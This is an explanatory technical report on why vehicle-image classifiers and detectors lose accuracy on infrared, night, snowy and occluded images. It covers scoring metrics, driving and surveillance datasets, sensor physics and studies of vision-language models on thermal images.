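# Why vehicle-image classifiers do worse on infrared, winter and occluded images

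## What do vehicle-image classifiers do, and how is a gap between conditions measured?

A vehicle-image classifier is a program that labels the vehicles in a picture of a road by type (car, bus or truck), by colour, and by whether the front or rear is showing. Carmakers build classifiers into driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, cities run them on traffic cameras, and police use them to search surveillance images for a particular vehicle. Nearly all are neural networks, which learn to label from large sets of examples rather than from written rules. Their average scores are often high, but a classifier with a high average can still fail frequently in one condition. A condition is the circumstances of the picture, such as night, infrared capture, snowfall, or occlusion, where something in front blocks part of the vehicle.

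Silva, Remer and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios*, trained a network to judge whether a picture shows enough of a vehicle for someone to recognise its make and model. On images from cameras not used in training, the network was right 96.8% of the time. On the "unsuitable" images, where the headlights, grille or other key parts are hidden or missing, it scored only 47.5% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. Overall accuracy was still high because only 641 of the 27,037 test images were unsuitable. A program that always answered "suitable" would have been right 97.6% of the time, more often than the trained network.

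### Tasks and categories

Whole-image classification gives the entire picture one label, such as "rain" or "night". Attribute classification takes a picture cropped around one vehicle and names its make, model, type or colour, mostly for surveillance. In *Toward Unified Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification and Automatic License Plate Recognition*, Lima, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) took 24,945 images from the cameras of the Military Police of Paraná, in Brazil, and trained networks to tell apart 13 colours, 26 makes, 136 models and 14 types. Police can use the predicted attributes to search for a blue Ford, or to catch a misread number plate when the registered vehicle does not match the one in the picture.

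Object detection also has to find the vehicles. A detector outputs a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Driving systems need this output because they must locate vehicles as well as recognize them. Detectors are also used with roadside cameras. The images in *BMD-45* (2026), for example, come from 3,679 cameras in Bengaluru's Safe City network and have boxes for 14 kinds of vehicle.

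Many working systems chain a detector to a classifier, and the two can fail separately. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports severe detection losses on unlit rural roads for a traffic-sign system running on in-vehicle hardware, while the classifier remained competitive on the signs the detector found. Scoring rules can hide such detection failures. The evaluation in *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) leaves out frames in which the detector found nothing, so a truck the detector misses never counts against the classifier.

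A classifier's category is the label it must give an image. Usually the category is a kind of vehicle and the condition is a separate fact about the picture, but in some systems the category is itself a condition, such as "unsuitable". The categories in *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) include weather type, ground condition and snow on the windshield. Lima and colleagues gave infrared images their own "colour" class because these images carry no colour information. Infrared was a disadvantage on the other tasks. For example, infrared images made up 21.5% of the images but 53.4% of the errors in naming the make. Categories based on conditions are not sharply defined. When two people independently marked whether a picture showed a vehicle's colour reliably, Silva and colleagues measured their agreement beyond chance at 0.69 on one sample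 and 0.62 on another, where 1 is perfect.

### The networks

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image and computes how well the few pixels at each position match each filter. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, combining edges into wheels and headlights, and these into whole vehicles. ResNet-50 and EfficientNetV2, which appear repeatedly in vehicle studies, are convolutional networks.

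A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and compares each patch with all the others in every layer. ViT/B-16, a common version, uses patches 16 pixels wide, so a 224-by-224-pixel image becomes 196 patches. Patches showing the front badge and the roofline can affect each other's representations from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network combines information from distant parts of the image only after several layers.

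Most teams build either kind from a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs of animals, tools, vehicles and other everyday things. This first stage, called pretraining, gives the network general-purpose detectors of edges, textures and shapes, learned overwhelmingly from ordinary colour photographs.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on vehicle images, updating either the last layer only or every layer. In Lima and colleagues' tests, EfficientNetV2 named the make correctly in 42.6% of images with only the last layer retrained and in 94.4% with every layer retrained. Their two transformers did better with only the last layer retrained, which Lima and colleagues attribute to transformers' need for more data. The training settings may also be a cause. Silva and colleagues used more images and a starting learning rate (the size of each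 adjustment) a hundred times smaller, and their fully retrained transformer, ViT/B-16, came within one percentage point of EfficientNetV2's accuracy on all three of their tasks when training and test images came from the same pool.

### The scores

For one category, say bus, a true positive (TP) is a bus that the classifier labels "bus", a false positive (FP) is something else that it labels "bus", and a false negative (FN) is a bus that it labels as something else. Then:

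precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it lies nearer to the lower of the two. For a whole test set there are two kinds of accuracy:

micro accuracy = images labelled correctly / all images

macro accuracy = the average, over categories, of the share of each category's images labelled correctly

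An invented test set of 900 cars and 100 buses shows how far these can part.

| True category | Labelled "car" | Labelled "bus" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 890 | 10 | 900 |
| Bus | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Micro accuracy is 930 out of 1,000, or 93%, but the classifier mislabels most buses. Recall is 98.9% for cars and 40% for buses, so macro accuracy is 69.4%. Precision for buses is 40 out of 50, or 80%, so their F1 is 53.3%. Labelling every image "car" would still give 90% micro accuracy.

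Real systems show the same gap between micro and macro accuracy. Lima and colleagues' best colour classifier reached 93.5% micro accuracy and 71.5% macro accuracy, because black, white and silver cars are common and beige or brown ones are rare. A perfect score is not always possible, since some pictures do not show the colour in the official record. After a manual check of one system's errors, *Revisiting Vehicle Color Recognition in Long-Tailed Surveillance Scenarios* (2026) estimated that colour accuracy on surveillance images can reach at most about 96.8% micro and 88.5% macro.

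A slice is the part of a test set that shares one condition or category. The per-condition gap is the difference between a model's score on one condition and its score on a reference condition, usually clear daytime. The invented table can also show how a gap arises when the condition has no effect on the classifier. Suppose the daytime slice is the one above, and the night slice holds 50 cars and 50 buses. If the classifier's error rates for each class are the same at night, its micro accuracy still falls from 93% to 69.4%. The mix of traffic is then a confounder, something that varies with the condition and could explain the gap instead. Confounders can also make a condition look easier than it is. A sign-detection system in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) missed 0.27% of signs in heavy snow and 0.52% in clear weather. The paper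 attributes this to people driving more slowly in snow, which keeps each sign in view for more frames.

The usual test of whether a detector's box is correct is intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The box counts as correct if this value is at least 0.5, the label is right, and no other box has already been matched to the same object. Each confidence threshold gives one precision and one recall. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP50 is the mean of that area over the categories.

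A deployed detector usually has one fixed threshold, which can cause a loss that mAP50 leaves out because it covers all thresholds. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, applied 17 kinds of artificial degradation to photographs and looked for the threshold that gave a person detector its best F1. That threshold was about 0.27 on clean images and about 0.05 on heavily pixelated ones. Using the clean-image threshold everywhere gave an average F1 of 0.641 across conditions, compared with 0.662 when each condition had its best threshold. This average is also a "macro" score, but it is taken over conditions rather than categories, and readers can't tell from the word "macro" alone which kind a paper means.

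To compare losses between models, researchers often use the relative drop:

relative drop = 100 × (clear-weather score − score in the condition) / clear-weather score

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with mAP50 and sets any negative result to zero. The choice between relative and absolute loss can reverse a ranking. At night, the transformer-based detector DETR had a relative drop of 62.9%, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional YOLO11m. But DETR lost only 18 points of mAP50 while YOLO11m lost 37, because DETR started from a much lower score.

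### Two driving datasets

Much of the evidence on weather and darkness comes from two collections of road images. The first, *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), contains 100,000 dashcam videos of 40 seconds each from tens of thousands of drivers, mainly around New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other populous parts of the United States. Annotators labelled the frame at the tenth second of each video. They drew boxes around objects in ten categories, marked those partly hidden by something else (roughly half), and tagged the whole image with its weather, type of scene and time of day.

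BDD100K's weather tags are coarse. "Snowy" covers everything from a few flakes to a blizzard, and it describes the weather rather than the state of the road. The images are also unevenly spread across the tags, with about 53,500 tagged "clear", 7,900 "snowy" and only 181 "foggy". Roughly one image in nine has its weather tagged "undefined", a value that *Robust Onion* (2026) also lists for time of day. A later project, *Additional Context Annotation for the BDD100K Dataset*, added 11 attributes to about 80,000 of the images, including precipitation, the road, reflections and whether the windshield is clear, so that others can score a model under more specific conditions.

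*ACDC* (2021) introduced the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, which contains 4,006 adverse images split equally among fog, rain, snow and darkness. Each is paired with a picture of the same place in normal conditions. The adverse images come from drives in Switzerland, each recorded in a single adverse condition, and show only the stretches where that condition was intense. "Snow" means falling snow or snow on the ground. The pairing holds the place constant but not the traffic, and the position of the camera on the car varied with the condition.

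Some test slices from both datasets are very small. Mahin and colleagues' night slice from ACDC contains only 22 trucks, yet the truck score makes up a quarter of their four-category average. Their rain slice may include some normal-weather counterparts, because it holds 1,661 images and ACDC has only about 1,000 adverse rain images. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) uses deliberately unbalanced test sets drawn from BDD100K, with 1,000 clear images and only 100 rainy or snowy ones. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, chance alone can move its score by about 8 points either way on 100 images, and by about 2.5 points on 1,000.

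### The test designs

The most common design pools images from all conditions and divides them at random into training and test sets. This measures how well a model does in each condition after training on all of them. However, a random split can put near-identical pictures of one car in both sets. Lima and colleagues avoided this by keeping all images of a vehicle in the same set. Silva and colleagues don't mention doing this for their pooled test, which includes a dataset with 4,500 images of 150 vehicles, so their pooled scores may be somewhat too high.

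A stricter design trains a model only on clear daytime images and tests it on everything else, which measures its performance in conditions absent from its training. Yu and colleagues compared this design with the pooled one within BDD100K. They trained the same detector three times, on 30,000 images each time, and scored it with a stricter metric related to mAP50.

| Training images | Daytime test | Non-daytime test | Gap |
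|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime only | 30.6 | 23.6 | 7.0 |
| Random mix | 29.5 | 26.0 | 3.5 |
| Non-daytime only | 25.9 | 25.3 | 0.6 |

In these old results from an old detector, training on a mix of daytime and non-daytime images halved the gap, which suggests that about half of it came from unfamiliarity with non-daytime images. The rest could come from the darkness itself or from differences in night traffic and roads. Training only on non-daytime images nearly closed the gap, but mostly by making the daytime score worse, so the gap is hard to interpret without both scores.

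Mahin and colleagues also trained on clear daytime images from BDD100K, but they tested on ACDC. Their clear-weather score comes from American dashcams, and their other scores come from Swiss roads and a different camera, so comparing them does not isolate the loss due to the environment, although the paper says it does. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in Swiss fog than in clear American daylight, a difference that fog is unlikely to explain. ACDC's own normal-condition images would have been a better reference, and 1,503 of them have annotations.

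Such differences between training and test images are called domain shift. Researchers can also study them directly by training a model on images from one set of cameras and testing it on images from another, which is the situation a city faces when it installs a model that someone else trained. Silva and colleagues ran several versions of this test. EfficientNetV2's F1 on unsuitable images was 84.9% with pooled data and 68.8% on unseen datasets that mixed camera types. It was 56.7% when the model was trained on general images and tested on images from fixed traffic cameras, and 47.5% when those roles were reversed.

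The cameras account for only part of that last fall. Unsuitable images make up 11.7% of the pooled data but only 2.4% of the test set behind the 47.5%, and F1 drops as a category becomes rarer, because false alarms from the common category make up a larger share of the images flagged. If the network had equal precision and recall on the pooled data and kept the same error rates on the new test set, its F1 would still fall from about 85% to about 64%, which is more than half of the observed loss. In the test on unseen datasets, unsuitable images were more common, at 20.4%, and unchanged error rates would have raised F1 to about 88%. The fall to 68.8% therefore understates how much worse the network became.

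## Why do infrared and night images cause more errors?

Many traffic cameras switch from colour to infrared after dark, which changes the images more than moving a classifier to a different colour camera does. An infrared image has one channel (a single brightness value for each pixel) instead of three, and its brightness values record infrared rather than visible light. Errors can rise because the image lacks detail that the task needs, which more training cannot restore. They can also rise because the detail appears in a form that was rare in the training images, in which case more training should help. Most studies measure only the combined effect, but a few allow a rough estimate of each.

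### What the sensor records

| Band | Wavelength (micrometres) | What the sensor records | Main losses for vehicle recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, at night | 0.4–0.7 | Reflected lamplight | Colour, fine detail, anything close to a headlight |
| Near-infrared | 0.75–1.3 | Reflected light, usually from the camera's own lamp | All colour, some fine contrast |
| Short-wave infrared | about 1–2.5 | Reflected light | All colour, the usual brightness of wet or snowy surfaces |
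| Thermal | 3–5 or 7–14 | Heat radiation from the objects themselves | Colour, badges, objects as warm as their background |

Night images are noisier because less light reaches the camera's sensor. Photons arrive at random moments, so a pixel that collects N photons on average fluctuates by about √N. A daytime pixel with 10,000 photons varies by about 1%, and a night pixel with 100 photons by about 10%, which is enough to hide the faint edges of a badge or a door. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs moving vehicles, and amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise.

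Headlights are so much brighter than the bodywork that the pixels around them reach their maximum value, and light scattered in the lens spreads over the grille, badge and number plate. An approaching car may appear as little more than two white discs. Mahin and colleagues tested the detectors DETR and YOLO11m on colour images, and both lost more than half of their mAP50 at night.

Ordinary camera sensors detect near-infrared light, which lies just beyond red, but a filter blocks it by day. At night, a surveillance camera moves the filter aside and switches on an infrared lamp that people cannot see. The camera still records reflected light, so a car's windows, lights and badges appear in their usual places, but the image has no colour. Some paints and plastics that look black by day also reflect infrared well, so a badge that stands out from its grille in daylight can fade into it at night.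 The lamp's light weakens with distance, and a car twice as far away receives about a quarter as much. Lima and colleagues also note reduced contrast in fine details and overexposure from headlights in their police images.

Short-wave infrared cameras need a different sensor material, but they also form images from reflected light. Water strongly absorbs parts of this band, so snow and wet roads look much darker than in a photograph.

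A thermal camera needs no lamp, because every object gives off heat radiation. How much depends on the object's temperature and on its emissivity, the fraction it emits of the most that any surface could emit at that temperature. For an opaque surface:

signal ≈ ε × B(T) + (1 − ε) × B(T of the surroundings)

Here ε is the emissivity and B(T) is the radiation of a perfect emitter at temperature T. The second term is heat from the surroundings that the surface reflects. If a vehicle and the road behind it have the same emissivity and the same surroundings, the reflected parts cancel:

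contrast ≈ ε × [B(T of the vehicle) − B(T of the road)]

Paint colour does not appear in this formula. A badge is usually about as warm as the grille behind it, so only a difference in emissivity can make it visible. Ordinary glass blocks long-wave heat radiation, so a windscreen looks like a blank panel. However, headlights cause little glare, and warm objects stand out in complete darkness. *T-CLIP* (2026) describes the normal order of brightness in a thermal road scene, from darkest to brightest, as sky, road, then people and vehicles.

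When a vehicle and the road are equally warm, the contrast between them in a thermal image drops to zero, which engineers call thermal crossover. It is common around sunrise and sunset, because metal and asphalt warm and cool at different rates. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) found that their detector missed 37.7% of drones that differed in temperature from the background and 65.3% of those that did not. The equally warm drones may also have been smaller or in front of busier backgrounds, and the study could not fully separate these causes. A car with a running engine is a much larger and warmer target, so the size of the loss does not carry over to road traffic, although the mechanism does. Adding a colour camera does not always help. *Multispectral State-Space Feature Fusion* (2025) reports that its detector, which combines colour and thermal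 images, struggles with distant objects whose heat matches the background.

The camera also removes contrast. According to *A Study on Presentation Attack Detection in Thermal Infrared*, uncooled thermal cameras can typically register temperature differences of 0.03 to 0.13 °C. Most of them then compress the sensor's 12 to 16 bits into 8, which leaves 256 levels of grey. If these levels are spread evenly over a scene that ranges from a sky at −20 °C to an exhaust pipe at 80 °C, each covers about 0.4 °C, several times coarser than the sensor's limit. When the exhaust pipe leaves the picture and the warmest object is a road at 20 °C, each level covers about 0.16 °C, and every other object changes shade even though its temperature stays the same. In one of Lenhard and colleagues' sequences, a detector lost a drone after an abrupt contrast shift of this kind, although the drone remained visible.

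Rain, fog and turbulent air between the object and the lens weaken the contrast further, as *Thermal Imager Range* explains. In *Contrast-Guided Cross-Modal Distillation for Thermal Object Detection*, Kim and An (2025) attribute three kinds of night-time error to low contrast and weak fine detail: several boxes around one object, missed small objects, and confusion between categories.

### One channel in a network trained on colour

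A network pretrained on colour photographs expects three numbers per pixel. The usual solution is to copy the single infrared channel three times, as Thushara, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2026) do in *Thermo-VL*. The effect on the first layer follows from how a filter works. At each position it multiplies the red, green and blue values by its weights and adds up the results:

output = sum over pixels of (w_red × red + w_green × green + w_blue × blue)

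When all three channels hold the same value x, this becomes:

output = sum over pixels of (w_red + w_green + w_blue) × x

A filter that detects borders between red and green might have weights of +1, −1 and 0 for the red, green and blue channels. When an infrared image is copied into all three channels, their values are equal, so the filter's output is zero everywhere. A filter for brightness edges still works because its three weights have the same sign and don't cancel out. The same applies to vision transformers, whose first step is also a weighted sum. The network therefore loses only its colour filters, as it would with a black-and-white photograph.

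Changes in the pattern of light and dark are a harder problem, especially in thermal images. A tyre is usually darker than the bodywork above it in a daylight photograph, but after a drive it is often warmer than the bodywork and so appears brighter in a thermal image. A filter that gives a positive output for a bright area above a dark one gives a negative output when the two are reversed, and many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, set negative outputs to zero. The wheel therefore activates different filters from those that the later layers learned to combine into a wheel, even though its outline is the same.

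Fine-tuning can correct much of this. In *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions*, Mehra, Riffard and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors on paired colour and short-wave infrared images of the same road scenes in sunny, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather. They tested the convolutional YOLOv8x and the transformer-based RF-DETR, both pretrained on colour photographs, before and after fine-tuning on 1,713 images of the same type as the test images. The scores are average precision on 800 test pairs, under a stricter overlap rule than mAP50.

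| Detector | Training | Colour images | Short-wave infrared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8x | Pretrained only | 33.5 | 22.0 | 11.5 |
| YOLOv8x | Fine-tuned | 39.6 | 32.8 | 6.8 |
| RF-DETR | Pretrained only | 41.2 | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| RF-DETR | Fine-tuned | 43.7 | 36.5 | 7.2 |

Each pair shows the same vehicles at the same moment, so neither traffic differences nor darkness can explain the gap. Fine-tuning closed 41% of the gap for YOLOv8x and 48% for RF-DETR. Similarly, adding night images to the BDD100K training set halved the night gap. Roughly half of the gap therefore seems to come from the models' unfamiliarity with the images, though the experiment does not separate the effects of missing colour and altered brightness.

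The other half could have more than one cause. Mehra and colleagues' annotators labelled every object visible in either picture, so an object that only the colour camera shows counts as a miss in infrared. The fine-tuning set was also much smaller than the set of colour photographs used in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, RF-DETR's errors were mostly missed objects. Its recall was 69.1% on colour images and 58.8% on infrared, while its precision fell only from 89.9% to 86.1%. The training images contained just 480 people, and RF-DETR's infrared score for that category fell slightly after fine-tuning, from 23.0 to 21.8.

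Training on thermal images may not be enough either, because thermal cameras process their images differently. Lenhard and colleagues trained identical detectors on recordings of the same drone flights from two thermal cameras. On images from the first camera, the detector trained on the second had an average precision of 61.4, compared with 62.5 for the one trained on the first. On images from the second camera, the detector trained on the first scored only 45.9, compared with 69.0 for the one trained on the second. Some cameras also output thermal images in false colour. Detectors trained on grey thermal images scored below 10 on a false-colour dataset, while a detector trained on that dataset scored 41.8. However, the grey and false-colour recordings also differed in viewpoint and scenery.

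### Infrared errors in police images

The best evidence on vehicle classification in infrared comes from UFPR-VeSV, Lima and colleagues' dataset of 24,945 police-camera images of 16,297 vehicles in Paraná. Most of the images come from fixed cameras on highways, city streets and rural roads in one municipality. Of the images, 5,372 (21.5%) are infrared, nearly all taken at night. Lima and colleagues divided the images into five parts and trained each network ten times, each time on a different set of three parts, and tested it on one of the other two.

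EfficientNetV2 did best, and the paper breaks down only that network's errors. Besides the 53.4% of errors on make mentioned earlier, infrared images account for 42.9% of its errors on model and 39.4% on type. These shares convert into error rates:

error on infrared = overall error × infrared share of errors / infrared share of images

For make, this is 5.6% × 0.534 / 0.215, or 13.9%.

| Task | Overall error | Error on infrared images | Error on other images | Ratio |
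|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make | 5.6% | 13.9% | 3.3% | 4.2 |
| Model | 9.1% | 18.2% | 6.6% | 2.7 |
| Type | 3.9% | 7.1% | 3.0% | 2.4 |

The calculation assumes that infrared images are as common in the test sets as in the whole collection. This is a safe assumption because each of the five parts served as the test set twice, so the ten test sets together contain every image twice.

The order of the ratios fits what infrared removes. Lima and colleagues mapped which areas of a picture most affected the network's answer, and found that these were mainly the manufacturer's badge for make and other features, such as the headlights, for model. A badge is small and depends on fine contrast, whereas little more than an outline is needed to tell a truck from a car. A front view helps with make because it shows the badge, but at night it also shows the headlights.

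The network still does worse on infrared images when it is allowed three guesses. Counting an answer as correct if the true make is among the top three lowers the overall error rate to 2.2%, and about 60% of the remaining errors are on infrared images. The same formula gives an error rate of roughly 6% on infrared images and 1% on the others.

Plate readers also make more errors on infrared images. The better of two plate readers misread 2.0% of plates overall, and infrared images made up 46.2% of the misreadings. That is about 4.3% of infrared plates and 1.4% of the rest. This matters for police who want to use a vehicle's appearance to catch misread plates, because the appearance check is less reliable when the plate has been misread. EfficientNetV2 identified the make correctly in 94.6% of images where the plate reader was right, but in only 85.7% of those where it was wrong.

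About a fifth of the training images were infrared, yet the error on make was still four times as high for infrared images. The missing detail may not explain the whole gap. Each run trained on about 3,200 infrared images spread over 136 vehicle models, an average of 24 per model, compared with 86 for ordinary images, and rare models had far fewer. More infrared images might have helped. The mix of vehicles may also change at night, and some cameras may record more than others, but the paper does not break down the infrared errors by vehicle or camera. Photographs of the same vehicles by day and in infrared would show how much these differences matter.

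Lima and colleagues trained two families of networks differently, so their results don't show which handles infrared better, or even which is better overall. They tested three convolutional networks (EfficientNetV2, MobileNetV3 and ResNet-50) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin Transformer V2). In the main comparison, they retrained every layer of the convolutional networks, each of which named the make correctly in at least 91.3% of images. They retrained only the last layer of the transformers, which reached 58.1% (ViT-B/16) and 51.6% (Swin). When they retrained only the last layer of the convolutional networks, none did better than 51.0%.

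### Vision-language models on thermal images

Vision-language models, such as GPT and Gemini, answer written questions about images. They learn from far more images than a vehicle classifier does, mostly colour photographs. Their results on thermal images seem to conflict.

*ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on about 55,000 questions. Nearly all the recent models could tell a thermal image from a colour one, but many failed when the answer depended on temperature. When asked which of two people had the warmer forehead, nose or chest, the open models were right 37% to 61% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, and people scored 84%. Some models answered 37 °C, normal body temperature, regardless of the picture.

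The paper's table contains exceptions to its conclusion that current models consistently fail at estimating temperature. When reading the temperature at a marked point using a colour scale beside the image, Gemini 3 Pro was off by 1.9 °C on average, people by 2.7 °C, and InternVL 3, a large open model, by 3.6 °C. On the task of comparing two people, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74%, below the human result.

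A model can score well on other temperature questions in ThermEval without reading the image, because skin temperatures lie in a narrow range and a fixed guess can come close. On questions about a named body part at a distance of six feet, ChartGemma, a small model built for reading charts, had an average error of 1.0 °C, compared with 1.2 °C for people. Yet the same model could not recognise a thermal image once its colours had changed.

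Thermo-VL-Bench, the test that Thushara and colleagues built, gives a more favourable result. It contains about 15,000 yes-or-no questions on 3,148 pairs of colour and thermal images. Some questions come with the colour image, some with the thermal image and some with both. Four general models scored as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Colour | Thermal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | 76.2 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
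| Qwen2.5-VL | 83.0 | 86.3 | 76.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 90.0 | 78.7 | 85.9 |
| Molmo | 88.7 | 81.2 | 75.8 |

Two of the four models did slightly better on thermal images than on colour ones. However, the difference between the scores doesn't isolate the effect of thermal imaging, because each set of images has its own questions. GPT-5.1 wrote the questions, and people then discarded about a fifth of them, including any that could not be answered from the chosen image. This screening removes cases where the thermal image lacks the necessary detail, which are the cases that hurt a vehicle classifier most.

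The two benchmarks also test different skills. A model can tell whether somebody is standing on a path from the person's outline, which is clear in a thermal image because the person is warm. To read a temperature, it has to match a shade to a scale and convert it into a number. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 86.3% on Thermo-VL-Bench's thermal questions but did worse than chance in ThermEval's comparison of two people.

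*IF-Bench* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 models on 680 multiple-choice questions about 499 infrared images. Most models scored above 90% on identifying the scene, but average scores for counting objects and judging their positions were below 60%. Vision-language models also do poorly on such tasks with colour photographs, so without a colour version of the same questions, we cannot tell how much of the difficulty is due to infrared.

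Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of unfamiliar appearance from that of missing information. They used an image-editing model to turn each infrared picture into a realistic colour one, and gave Qwen2.5-VL only the colour version. The conversion makes the picture look familiar, but apart from plausible guesses it cannot add information the sensor did not record. Accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.8% on recognising actions and from 42.7% to 46.1% on counting. It fell from 58.9% to 50.0% on questions about heat, because the conversion discards the temperatures. Unfamiliar appearance therefore seems to have lowered this model's accuracy by a few points on questions about shape and position.

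Stronger models appear to lose less from the unfamiliar look of infrared images. In *Right Answer, Wrong Heat*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to newer models. From the infrared images alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86.2% correctly and GPT-5.5 82.8%. When given only the colour conversions, they scored 80.7% and 77.0%, so for these two models the information lost in conversion mattered more than the familiar look it added. Several small models improved instead; InternVL3.5-2B, for example, rose from 64.9% to 68.8%.

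Models sometimes answered correctly without relying on heat. Huang and colleagues asked each model to explain its choice, then separately prompted GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge the explanation. On average across 11 models, 36.9% of correct answers came with inadequate evidence, often colour, material or texture that an infrared image does not show. This was most common for questions about the scene (49%) and least common for those about thermal features (13%). Both judges were also among the models tested, so the scores those two models received are less reliable than the differences between question types.

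## How much of the winter loss is caused by snow?

Winter nights are longer, so darkness causes part of the loss that appears to come from snow. Winter images also differ from summer ones because flakes fall between the camera and the vehicles, snow lies on the road and the cars, the lens gets wet or dirty, the sun stays low, and people drive more slowly or stay at home. Images tagged "snowy" can contain any mixture of these conditions, and most studies report one score for all such images.

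### What winter does to an image

A snowflake hides more of the image the closer it is to the camera. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a flake 5 millimetres wide spans 5 pixels at one metre and a tenth of a pixel at 50 metres, so near flakes appear as separate blobs or streaks. A flake falling at one metre per second moves one centimetre during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, which makes a streak 10 pixels long at one metre. Streaks hide scattered patches of a vehicle and add edges that do not belong to any object.

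Distant flakes are too small to see individually, but together they form a pale veil, as fog does. The contrast between a vehicle and its background then shrinks with distance:

share of contrast left = e^(−3d / V)

Here d is the distance to the vehicle and V is the visibility, the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains. A car 100 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast when visibility is 1,000 metres, and 22% when it is 200 metres. Moderate snowfall can leave nearby traffic looking almost unchanged, while extreme snowfall hides all but the nearest vehicles.

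Snow on the ground changes how much a car stands out from its background. Asphalt reflects roughly 10% of light, fresh snow 85%, white paint 80% and black paint 5%. A white car is therefore about eight times as bright as asphalt but nearly as bright as snow, while a black car is half as bright as asphalt and a seventeenth as bright as snow. Snow should make dark cars easier to find and white ones harder, and an average over all colours can hide both changes. Snow on the vehicle itself covers the badge, headlights and number plate, and Lima and colleagues' network relied mainly on the badge to identify the make.

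Dirt, salt spray, water and ice on the lens stay in the same place from frame to frame while the scene moves. They are far out of focus, so even a small drop blurs a wide area. None of the studies below measures this effect separately, so any loss it causes is included in the weather scores.

The height of the winter sun depends on latitude. In Stockholm, the noon sun stands about 54° above the horizon in late June and 7° in late December. A car 1.5 metres tall casts a noon shadow of about one metre in June and nearly 12 metres in December. A low sun also shines directly into cameras that face it, and the glare hides vehicles much as headlights do at night.

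In *EVISCOPE*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a camera-and-radar detector on MAN TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from trucks. Its average precision was 26.5 on all 2,995 validation frames, 21.9 on the 360 dark frames and 16.1 on the 200 frames with glare. Glare frames scored 34% to 40% below the overall figure at every distance. However, the type of road matters at least as much, with highway frames scoring 28.0 and city frames 12.4. They do not report how many of the glare frames came from cities.

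### How much snow the datasets contain

Becker and colleagues counted the labelled images in BDD100K by weather and time of day. Of 79,863 images, 6,318 (7.9%) have the tag "snowy".

| Weather tag | Daytime | Night | Dawn or dusk | All | Share at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 14,218 | 26,158 | 2,311 | 42,690 | 61% |
| Rainy | 2,918 | 2,494 | 383 | 5,808 | 43% |
| Snowy | 3,284 | 2,522 | 510 | 6,318 | 40% |

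The totals include a few images with no time of day. A larger share of the clear images than of the snowy ones were taken at night, even though winter nights are long. A detector that does worse at night but is unaffected by snow would therefore score higher on the snowy images. The "clear" tag is also doubtful for night images. Annotators marked 8,590 daytime images as overcast but only 90 night images, probably because they could not see the clouds in the dark.

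The snow tag describes the weather, not the road, so these counts do not show how many of the roads have snow on them. Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025) state in *SnowyLane* that BDD100K has only a few images of falling snow and none of snow-covered roads. The count of more than 6,000 images doesn't fit the first claim, but it can't settle the second. Among other collections, ACDC has only about 1,000 snow images, and the TruckScenes validation set has 40 snow frames from two scenes, which Lyu and colleagues considered too few to score.

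### A year of roadside video

The largest winter test of roadside cameras in this report is the Traffic Surveillance Benchmark for Occluded vehicles under various Weather conditions (*TSBOW*; Huynh, Tran and colleagues, 2026). It consists of 198 videos, more than 32 hours in all, filmed over a full year by traffic cameras in Suwon, South Korea. Annotators drew 1.13 million boxes by hand on 48,061 frames, and a detector trained on those frames labelled the remaining 3.2 million frames. The labels cover eight categories: car, bus, truck, small truck, pedestrian, micromobility (bicycles, motorbikes and scooters), "others", and "unidentified", which is for vehicles too blurred or corrupted to name.

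Huynh and colleagues took four detectors pretrained on ordinary photographs, fine-tuned them on part of the hand-labelled frames, and tested them on 29,621 others. Three are YOLO models, and the fourth, RT-DETR-x, is transformer-based.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8x | 0.783 | 0.705 | 0.733 |
| YOLO11x | 0.786 | 0.696 | 0.734 |
| YOLOv12x | 0.806 | 0.662 | 0.744 |
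| RT-DETR-x | 0.731 | 0.740 | 0.718 |

The test frames come from the first five minutes of each video and the training frames from the last three, with two minutes for validation in between. The detectors had therefore trained on every camera's view in the same light and weather, so the scores measure how well they find new traffic in a familiar scene. On a separate set of scenes from Suwon and Seoul, YOLOv12x reached an average precision of 0.846 for cars, compared with 0.959 in the main test. When trained on UA-DETRAC, a set of Chinese traffic videos with no snow, it reached only 0.558 on those scenes. Huynh and colleagues attribute this low score to missed distant vehicles, not to weather.

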